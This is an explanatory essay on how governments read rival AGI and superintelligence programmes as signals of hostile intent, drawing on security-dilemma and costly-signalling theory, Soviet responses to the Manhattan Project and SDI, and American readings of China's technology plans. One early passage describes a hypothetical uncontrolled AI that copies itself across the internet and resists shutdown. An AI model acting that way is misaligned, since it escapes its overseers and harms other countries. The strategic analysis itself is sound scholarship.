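# National AGI projects and bids for superintelligence as signals of hostile intent

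## How a government's AI plans can alarm a rival

Governments announce artificial intelligence programmes for many reasons, such as winning money from a legislature, building better weapons or following another country's lead. Some announcements go further and speak of winning a race or dominating the technology, and some borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A rival government then has to judge whether this language is mostly a budget request or describes a real attempt to gain lasting power over everyone else. If it believes the attempt is real, it may want to act while it still can. A wrong judgement could lead it to start a needless conflict or to recognise a real threat too late.

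Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the Cold War, and most of the useful concepts come from their work on nuclear rivals. A few terms are specific to AI.

### AGI, superintelligence and strategic monopoly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ on how capable those humans must be, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as its standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

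The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, which is a large part of why governments worry about who gets there first. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it, each working on the next generation of AI. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Rendall and his co-authors take the possibility seriously but report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

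A strategic monopoly exists when one state's AI gives it power that no rival can check, even by nuclear deterrence. An AI-built cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power grid would be a huge advantage, but the victim could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lesser position "subnuclear dominance". A monopoly would require a way to defeat the retaliation itself, such as tracking every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that nothing gets through. Such a capability may be impossible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded worries about a first strike could still make states quick to strike in a crisis.

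A national AI project is an AI development programme that a government leads, funds or directs, whether or not it owns the laboratories. The definition is broad because a rival may care little about ownership. A declaration is a public statement by a government or leader about the aims of its AI effort, including speeches, official plans and programme names.

A rival might fear such a project whether it goes well or badly. If it goes well, the state that controls the AI could disarm or coerce everyone else. If its builders lose control, the AI might pursue goals that nobody intended, copy itself across the internet and resist being switched off, and the damage would spread to other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues treat both outcomes as threats to the survival of other states. Reassuring a rival is unusually hard because a promise to use superintelligence kindly does not reduce the chance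 of losing control of it, and better control makes the AI a more dependable weapon.

### The security dilemma

Two countries may end up in an arms race even if neither wants to dominate anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. States live under anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce promises or rescue them. Each therefore looks after its own safety, but the policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. The others respond in kind, the first state sees their response as confirmation of its fears, and the competition reinforces itself. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with naming this process the "spiral model" and stresses that it can trap states that seek only security.

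Leaders' misjudgments of their opponents make the spiral worse. According to Snyder's survey of Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis* (2000), leaders tend to overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause, and to underestimate how far those actions are a reaction to their own. If a government expands its AI programme because it fears falling behind, its rival may therefore think that government started the spiral.

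Jervis thought the dilemma was less severe when defending is easier than attacking. He thought it eased further when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, since a state can then protect itself without appearing to threaten anyone. Border forts, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) rejects this part of the theory and argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. Even if Jervis is right, AI fits his conditions poorly, because nobody knows whether it will favour attackers or defenders, and its military and civilian forms are very hard to tell apart.

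Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, contrasts missile silos with fermenters. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

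Like a fermenter, AI infrastructure has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. The same laboratory and data centre can be used to run a consumer chatbot, search for new medicines or design a cyberweapon, with much the same chips and engineers. A rival can photograph the building from space but cannot see which of these jobs the machines are doing. To find out, it would need better spies or inspectors inside, and inspectors would see a company's most valuable secrets. Relative strength is also hard to judge because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same programmes and reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

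### What makes a statement informative

A rival can't easily resolve this ambiguity about hardware by relying on what the other government says about its purposes, because such statements are often "cheap talk", meaning they are about as easy to make when false as when true. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments judge their adversaries, gives the standard reason for ignoring cheap talk: benign and malign states can both make a gesture that requires no sacrifice, so an observer can't tell from the gesture which kind of state made it.

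The claim that costless statements, or cheap talk, convey nothing to a rival is too strong as a universal rule. *The Scope of Demands* describes a model of Fearon's in which the size of a state's costless demands conveys nothing to an adversary, then shows that this result depends on the model's assumptions. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, changes one of them by letting threatened states build arms, look for new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In that setting, cheap talk can change what a rival believes about a state's intentions. A determined state may also keep quiet even though speaking up would have avoided a war. One explanation is that a rival that can prepare for trouble will do so when it hears a threat, and those preparations may badly hurt the state that made it.

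A costly signal is an act or commitment with drawbacks too great for a state with different intentions to accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can send one. A leader who ties hands arranges to suffer later if he fails to follow through, typically because voters or other domestic audiences will punish him for breaking his word. A leader who sinks costs uses resources up front that he cannot recover, as when he mobilises troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to fight for distant allies believable.

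In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although doing so creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Real signals usually both sink costs and tie hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that mobilising troops, the textbook case of sinking costs, also ties hands. He adds two further types, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A state bears reducible costs up front but can recover them if it does what it said it would. In his experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three mechanisms did so only when the costs were high.

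Counterparts in AI are easy to find. A president who promises voters that the country will build superintelligence by a certain date has tied his hands to some degree. A treasury that pays for a giant data centre has sunk costs, and will owe instalments on its electricity and staff for years. These commitments show that a government is serious about AI, but not that it wants a monopoly. A commitment distinguishes two kinds of state only if one of them would refuse to make it, and a country that wanted only growth and better hospitals might pay for the data centre too.

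Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. In Snyder's account, signals are messages that a state can send "on the cheap", whereas indices are features of its behaviour that are too costly or too integral to the state to fake. Snyder treats the pair as the forerunner of cheap talk and costly signals. The two pairs don't quite match, because a state need not send an index; an observer can simply notice it. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An official who believes that governments start conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home will take unrest in a rival country as a warning, and the rival is unlikely to stage riots to mislead him. An official who doesn't believe the theory will learn nothing from the same riots. An index is therefore only as good as the theory that links it to intentions, and nobody has a tested theory of that kind for AI.

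The rival is also rarely the only audience for a government's declarations, and often not the main one. Voters like to hear that their country will lead. Legislators fund a programme more readily if it answers a foreign threat, investors look for a sign that the state will buy or at least not interfere, and allies want to know that they have backed the stronger side. The same sentence about dominance can please all of them, but the rival reads it too. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, where the talk of a race plainly serves a domestic argument about regulation.

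### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such talk should matter. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that a rival puts the chance that a state is making a bid for a strategic monopoly at 10%. It thinks that a state making a bid would talk of dominance with probability 0.6. A state not making one would do so with probability 0.4, because of all those domestic listeners. Then the state talks of dominance. The rule gives:

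P(bid | talk) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

In a hypothetical group of 100 such states, 10 are making a bid for superintelligence. Six of those 10 talk of dominance, and so do 36 of the other 90. Six of the 42 states that talk of dominance, or one in seven, are therefore making a bid, so the talk raises the rival's estimate that a state is making one from 10% to about 14%.

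Now suppose that instead of hearing talk of dominance, the rival sees the state move most of the country's advanced chips from paying customers to a closed military site. A state making a bid would do this with probability 0.6, the same as for the talk, but a state with other aims would do it with probability only 0.05. The estimate rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. It is higher than for the talk only because a state with other aims is less likely to move the chips, and that probability is usually the one to argue about.

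Repeated speeches about dominance may add little evidence, because one electoral strategy can produce them all. If it does, the rival learns almost nothing from the tenth speech that it did not learn from the first, and treating all ten as independent evidence would push the estimate too high, to about 87%. Talk of dominance can even be evidence against a real bid. If a state making a real bid expected sabotage and mostly kept quiet, so that it talked of dominance with probability 0.3, hearing such talk should lower the estimate to about 8%.

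The official's starting estimate also matters. A more suspicious official who began at 40% would move to 50% after hearing the talk and to 89% after seeing the act. He and his calmer colleague could both apply the same rule correctly to the same evidence and still recommend different policies.

Real officials reason less systematically than this. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: American views of Soviet intentions under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. The evidence fitted what she calls selective attention better than theories in which observers judge intentions by costly signals or military capabilities. Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and gave more weight to vivid information that the other side could convey with little sacrifice,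 especially impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons inventories, which they had the staff and habits to count. Her theory also predicts that leaders who take office with hawkish views will dismiss even costly reassurance as a trick or a product of the adversary's domestic politics.

PoliSciData's *Material Actions Outweigh Words in Diplomatic Crises*, by contrast, summarises a study of over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin standoff of 1958–63. The study found that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than public or private statements did. This is probably compatible with Yarhi-Milo's findings, since Berlin was an acute crisis and she studied judgements about long-term aims. A national AI project raises questions about a government's long-term aims, so a rival may give a memorable slogan more weight than Bayes' rule would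 justify.

The example leaves out opportunistic states, which Yarhi-Milo distinguishes from expansionist and status quo powers. An opportunistic state does not actively seek to overturn the balance of power but would take an easy chance to do so. Such a government might fund AI for its economy and only later discover that a monopoly was within reach. Its earlier statements of peaceful intent would therefore do little to reassure a rival, even if they were sincere.

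### MAIM and trigger events

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which a state that seeks a strategic monopoly through AI faces preventive sabotage by its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues coined the term by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The possible actions they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities beyond AI. On their account, a state can expect to lose its project if even one rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, so it matters a great deal how rivals form such beliefs.

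A trigger event is an event that a state decides is enough to justify action against a rival's AI project. It could be an act, such as starting a training run in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, or a declaration. A state may publish its triggers as a warning, keep them secret, or have none until something happens that it finds intolerable. It cannot derive them from Bayes' rule, because the probability that justifies action depends on what the state expects to lose by striking an innocent project or by waiting too long. One government might act on a 14% chance of a bid for superintelligence, while another might consider a 57% chance too low.

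## How Moscow read the Manhattan Project and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Soviet Union twice had to judge an American programme that threatened to leave it at a lasting disadvantage. The United States kept the first, the Manhattan Project, as secret as it could. The project's name has since become a slogan for AI programmes. President Ronald Reagan announced the second, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), on national television in 1983. SDI, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was a research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Many Soviet documents on both programmes are now public, so historians can compare what Soviet leaders said with what they funded.

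### The missing fission papers

Physicists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, at the end of 1938, and scientific journals carried the news within weeks. Soviet physicists could therefore see without espionage that a bomb might be possible. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the Soviet physicist Maslov (1941) used this mostly foreign research to argue that a chain reaction in uranium could release a large amount of energy in a short time. He urged the commissar to organise work on military uses, but his letter did not lead to a bomb programme.

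Foreign journals soon became less useful. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who feared a German bomb, wanted researchers in the United States to keep their fission results secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, at first rejected the idea, but during 1940 American physicists began to withhold their important papers on fission.

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Such a result would normally have drawn comments and repeat experiments from abroad, but the Americans didn't respond at all. Igor Golovin, a supporter of the later Soviet bomb project, recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog.

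By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile of him, he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

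In Jervis's terms, the missing papers were an index, because physicists had withheld them to keep their work from Germany, not to send Moscow a message. Flerov's reasoning was good because few other things would have removed one particular subject from the journals, although the war had also moved many physicists to work on radar and other weapons. The same inference would have been premature in 1940, when American physicists were already censoring themselves but their government was spending very little on uranium. Flerov also could not tell from the missing papers how large the American effort was or how close it had come to a weapon.

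Soviet intelligence could answer some of those questions, and had begun gathering information before Flerov wrote. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an essay on an espionage blog, John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in the office of the British minister Lord Hankey, supplied copies of secret documents after Moscow sent out a questionnaire on atomic research in the summer of 1941. Britain long remained a better source than the United States. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, the Soviet security chief Merkulov (1944) recorded that important data on the start of the American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943. Flerov's letter was therefore probably not the Soviet government's first warning, but it was useful because a specialist had reached the same conclusion without seeing any of the stolen papers.

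### Before and after Hiroshima

The main history of the Soviet project, David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes a government that did rather little with the extensive intelligence it had on the American project. Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that some of it was disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money. In September 1942 Stalin's war cabinet ordered uranium research to resume, and in 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. Flerov was recalled from the front to work there. The laboratory remained small and short of uranium while the Americans built industrial towns for their project.

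Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, thought atomic bombs would matter relatively little in a full-scale war, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power, Stalin already knew of the project and showed little interest.

The attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 changed Stalin's priorities. Two weeks later the Soviet government put a special committee under Beria in charge of building a bomb, with first claim on labour and materials, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. *Soviet nuclear espionage* claims that Soviet agents obtained the information they lacked by questioning the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945. This is doubtful, since the spy Klaus Fuchs had already given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb,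 and Bohr seems to have said little that the American government had not already published.

After years of good intelligence, the Soviet Union had set up only one modest laboratory, but it launched a crash programme within a fortnight of the bomb's use. The war explains much of the delay, because the country was fighting for survival and could hardly spare the resources. But Stalin also seems to have needed proof that the bomb worked and carried political weight before he treated it as urgent.

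### What Reagan announced

Before SDI, the United States and the Soviet Union had strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They reasoned that such defences would weaken mutual assured destruction, and that a race to build them would only lead both sides to build more missiles.

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a way out of this arrangement. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he asked whether free people could live secure in the knowledge that "we could intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they landed. He called on the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". He acknowledged that the work would probably take decades and might not be finished by the end of the century.

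Reagan's speech included reassurances that the research would respect the ABM Treaty and could open the way to abolishing nuclear weapons, and that "we seek neither military superiority nor political advantage". He also conceded in advance the main Soviet objection, that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) estimates that 80% of the speech was about the need to rearm against the Soviet threat, and earlier the same month Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

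Six days after Reagan announced SDI, reporters asked him what the Soviets would do while America made itself invulnerable. He replied that they seemed to be doing the same kind of research, according to the Reagan Library transcript (1983). He added that a future president could offer them the finished defence to prove that nobody needed missiles any more. Asked about sharing research data immediately, he said he hadn't given it any thought. He also denied that SDI was a crash programme like the wartime development of the atom bomb. He said the defence budget already included about $1 billion for research, some of which could be redirected, and he saw no need to double or triple it.

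In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, the physicist Yonas recalls working on the study that planned SDI in the summer of 1983, before he became SDI's first chief scientist. The study proposed $25 billion of research over five years, five times as much per year as the sum Reagan had mentioned. The aim was only to learn enough to decide whether to deploy anything. Chemical lasers in orbit, particle beams and ground-based lasers all needed many advances in basic science. The most controversial idea was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Reagan's science adviser later called "a pack of lies". In Yonas's judgement, SDI had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986.

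Reagan's statements about timing did little to help anyone judge the threat. In an interview in the Reagan Library (1985), he accepted that SDI could take 20 or 30 years but added that breakthroughs sometimes come suddenly. Yonas cites Reagan's later claim that the system could be ready to deploy within "a very few years", which Reagan's own arms control chief considered a vast exaggeration. The United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to an editors' introduction to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*.

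### Andropov's reply

The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded to SDI within days in the newspaper Pravda. The American ambassador, Hartman (1983), reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov saw missile defence as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to attack the Soviet Union without suffering retaliation. Andropov argued that the ABM Treaty had linked offensive and defensive weapons for good reason, and warned that his country would not allow the United States to gain military superiority. Hartman thought the tone was the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time, and noted that Andropov did not repeat the Soviet news agency's earlier charge that SDI would break the treaty.

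A missile shield can look like a weapon because a weak one is most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 400. The shield would be nearly useless against a full Soviet attack. But if the United States struck first and destroyed all but 300 of the warheads, the shield could stop all the rest. A rival that sees such a shield being built therefore has reason to worry, whatever the builder's motives are.

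The United States reasoned about Soviet defences in the same way. In an estimate quoted by Podvig (2017) in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation. The Soviets were also considering SDI alongside more accurate American missiles and the coming deployment of missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets at very short notice, as Podvig points out, and these looked to them like parts of one plan.

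Soviet officials also feared that SDI could be used to attack, a concern Americans were slow to notice. They called its technologies "space-strike weapons" because a laser powerful enough to destroy a missile in flight might also hit aircraft, command centres or cities without warning. American physicists who studied the question for the State Department in 1986 found such attacks technically possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, and advised that American representatives could credibly deny any offensive intent. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, had already told Reagan in June 1985 why such denials would not satisfy him: "Any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities, but not by public statements".

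Washington nonetheless kept offering reassurances. A State Department pamphlet described SDI as treaty-compliant research, comparable to what the Soviets had been doing for years, and as a prudent hedge in case they broke out of the treaty. Reagan repeated his offer to share the defence when he met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, but the Nuclear Museum notes that Gorbachev did not find it credible. He had good reason to doubt it, since there was nothing yet to share, a later president would have had to keep the promise, and Reagan risked little by making it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*, Gorbachev answered at their next meeting, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us."

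### What the Soviet government funded

Podvig's evidence comes mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. They show that the Soviet Union's practical response was much slower than its public one. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission that oversaw the defence industry held about 20 meetings, none of which dealt with anything that Podvig could link to Reagan's announcement. The Soviet Union did propose a treaty in August to ban space weapons, and it stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but these steps continued earlier policies. SDI did not formally exist until January 1984.

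A commission of Soviet scientists under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told the government that even prototypes of laser and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had itself worked for years on lasers for missile defence before closing that programme in 1978 because of poor performance.

The defence industry still asked for a Soviet SDI despite this advice. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two very large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, including the system around Moscow, while SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The programmes aimed to have the necessary technology ready by 1995, without committing the Soviet Union to deploy it.

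Most of the projects in this official effort to match the American programme already existed, and the industry had relabelled them. SK-1000 took in nearly every Soviet space launcher and satellite project, including the Mir space station, whose justification did not depend on SDI. Podvig suggests that the ministries bundled the projects together to secure resources, and he finds no sign that SDI added substantially to the burden of Soviet military spending. Because Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, he relies mostly on which systems the engineers built and flew.

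Soviet public statements about these programmes were no more reliable than Reagan's were about SDI. In December 1985, five months after the July decision, a reporter at a press briefing asked whether the Soviets would try to match SDI. *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted Velikhov's reply that "we are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind. Gorbachev first acknowledged similar Soviet research in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says*. An American analyst who believed the Soviet denials would have missed the programmes, and one who discovered the programmes might have mistaken old projects for a new Soviet bid for superiority.

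### How alarmed Soviet leaders were

Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was, partly because the same leaders were hearing very different things. Yonas collects passages from the military briefings Gorbachev received before his 1986 Reykjavik summit with Reagan. The briefers told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defence. They expected full-scale development of X-ray lasers and other exotic weapons in the second half of the 1990s, and said the Americans wanted a defence that would let through at most 0.1% of attacking missiles. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. Yonas speculates that an American disinformation campaign fed some of these fears.

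In interviews in 1993, the Soviet scientist Velikhov called the idea that SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union a "historic injustice", and Roald Sagdeev, the former head of the Soviet space research institute, called it "nonsense". But SDI could have alarmed Soviet leaders in 1986 without causing their state's collapse in 1991. A former department head in military intelligence said that nobody had considered a practical response to SDI, which is hard to reconcile with the decision of July 1985.

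The documents best support the view that Gorbachev was less afraid of a perfect American shield than of what his generals and factory directors would demand in response to an imperfect one. In March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should perhaps be less afraid of SDI. Before Reykjavik he said that the main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race, which the Soviet Union would lose because it was already at its limit. According to Podvig, the political leaders also doubted they could control their own defence industry, which wanted to build everything the Americans were building.

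### The talks at Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials took this for propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington. When the two men met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, they came close to agreeing to the proposal. Reagan said in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) that he had offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996.

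The talks failed over a single condition. Gorbachev wanted the two sides to keep SDI research and testing inside laboratories for ten years. According to the American record at the National Security Archive, he argued that this would put SDI "in a certain framework" without undermining it. Reagan thought it would kill the programme. In his account of the talks, on the website of the history centre RRCHNM, he said he had pledged to the American people not to trade SDI away. The pledge tied his hands, which made his commitment to SDI more believable but also made it harder for him to accept a limit on testing. Such a limit would have reassured Gorbachev far more than another promise to share SDI.

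Gorbachev left the Reykjavik summit saying that Washington wanted military superiority through SDI, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. But notes of a Politburo meeting, described by the National Security Archive, show that by 30 October he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to break, and it was too late for a deal.

Reagan later claimed, in his *Statement on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, that SDI had been "singularly effective" in bringing the Soviets to the bargaining table. The timing does not support this claim. The Soviets agreed in November 1984 to resume the talks they had abandoned a year earlier, and Podvig finds that their military estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. They also kept essentially the same negotiating positions as in 1983. An American assessment in the State Department's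 *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, listed stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two main arms control objectives. Podvig's documents suggest that Gorbachev wanted to stop it mainly because he saw it as an obstacle to cuts in offensive weapons, and that he never considered giving up missiles just to stop it.

### Cheaper countermeasures

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile shield. The ministries responded with two programmes, which the leadership approved in the summer of 1987. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help missiles get through the shield. Engineers proposed faster-burning engines that would give the defence less time to fire, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and better decoys. They also studied splitting the large SS-18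 missile into eight separate second stages soon after launch, which would multiply the targets. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the satellites on which the shield depended.

Most of this used proven technology. Soviet estimates put the whole of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5% of the cost of D-20 and less than 1% of the cost of SK-1000. The second comparison overstates how cheap the countermeasures were, since SK-1000 included most of the space programme, but they were still plainly affordable. The Soviets never put the Protivodeystviye measures into effect, because these were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

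The scientists' scepticism now became useful. In 1983 Velikhov's commission could tell the leadership that the American technology was distant, but Gorbachev's predecessors still had no answer to a ministry that wanted money to match it. By 1987 Gorbachev had a detailed and cheap alternative, and arms talks gave him a reason to prefer it. At their Washington summit that year, he told Reagan that SDI was a waste of money and to go ahead with it if he wished. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

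The space laser project Skif shows how far priorities had moved. It dated from 1976, and under the July 1985 decision engineers had to rush a mock-up into orbit. In February 1987 the government cancelled the onboard experiments that might have looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off on 15 May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, which probably spared Gorbachev some embarrassment. By September, work on its successor had stopped.

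SDI still left a military legacy. The Soviets deployed an improved anti-satellite system in April 1991, and in 1990 they twice flight-tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American missile defence plan. Podvig concludes that SDI encouraged the missile programmes its supporters hoped it would discourage.

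### Limits of the comparison

The Manhattan Project was a wartime weapons programme that the United States hid from the Soviet Union, then its ally, while SDI was a peacetime effort to build a defence against an open adversary. An AI project differs from both because it has civilian uses from the start. Flerov could treat an absence of fission papers as a sign of weapons work, but an AI laboratory that stops publishing may be protecting its products from competitors. Rivals also have no obvious AI counterpart to the ABM Treaty, which let each superpower know in advance what kinds of defence would alarm the other.

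Moscow did not launch a preventive attack on either programme, but the two cases give only modest grounds for expecting similar restraint over AI. During the war Stalin depended on American supplies and could not bomb factories in Tennessee. The Allies did attack an enemy's nuclear effort. In February 1943 British-trained Norwegian commandos sabotaged a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to German nuclear researchers. In the 1980s an attack on SDI would have risked nuclear war over a system that Soviet scientists expected to be well over a decade away from even a prototype. Moscow therefore had time to study it, negotiate about it and design cheap countermeasures. A government that believed a rival's AI could make a decade of progress in a year might not think it had that much time.

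## How Washington read China's national technology plans

Beijing published its technology plans with dates and percentage targets, so Washington had an easier start than Moscow had with the Manhattan Project. Moscow had to infer what was happening from spies' reports and the absence of published research. American officials still had to decide whether China's plans were a bid for dominance or a poorer country's attempt to catch up. When one of the plans provoked a trade war, Beijing stopped using its name. The American reaction to that change is a rare test of whether quieter language reassures a rival.

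### The published targets

In May 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's factories. The plan aimed to win Chinese manufacturers a larger share of world markets and make the country less dependent on foreign goods, according to a translation of the plan by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Foreigners worried more about China's numerical targets than about its aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies*, a briefing for members of Congress last updated in June 2026, lists the shares of Chinese demand that Chinese firms were supposed to meet between 2025 and 2030. The target was 80% for electric vehicles, batteries and high-performance computers, and 70% for industrial robots. A foreign company that sold robots to China could work out how much of the market would be left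 for foreign firms. The longer-term goals were for China to reach only "an intermediate level" among industrial countries by 2035 but to lead world manufacturing by 2049.

The State Council followed this in July 2017 with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion).

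An American official looking for hostile intent could find support for that reading in the plan. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and said that AI should strengthen national defence. It also called for civil-military integration, in which companies and the armed forces would share research and resources. But it gave companies the leading role in choosing technologies and told officials to follow the market. It admitted that China lacked high-end chips and original results in theory and algorithms, and it promised laws, ethical rules and ways to assess AI's safety. It justified the plan by saying that the major developed countries were already adopting AI strategies to protect their own security. This reasoning fits the spiral model, whether or not the State Council's fears were sincere.

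Several of the specialists who knew the plan best were less alarmed than Washington. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reports that the plan's four translators published three different views of it. One view was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the officials who had drafted it. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, added that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. On this view, officials set the 2030 goal partly to take the lead in something that was happening anyway.

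### How the plans entered American policy

Made in China 2025 had a documented effect on American tariffs. In March 2018 the Office of the United States Trade Representative published the results of an investigation under Section 301, a law that lets the United States penalise unfair foreign trade practices. On 15 June President Trump confirmed a 25% duty on about $50 billion of Chinese imports. In a statement quoted by the newsletter International Trade Compliance Update, he called Made in China 2025 a "strategic plan to dominate the emerging high-technology industries".

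Officials also used Made in China 2025 to choose which products to tax. They proposed 1,333 products in April, then read about 3,200 written comments and heard 121 witnesses. They kept 818 of the products and proposed another 284 that they thought benefited from Chinese industrial policies. USTR (2018) said the list focused on sectors that contributed to the plan or gained from it, such as robotics and aerospace. It left out televisions and mobile phones, which American consumers commonly buy. A notice in the Federal Register (2018) shows that officials had checked how far the April list covered technologies related to the plan.

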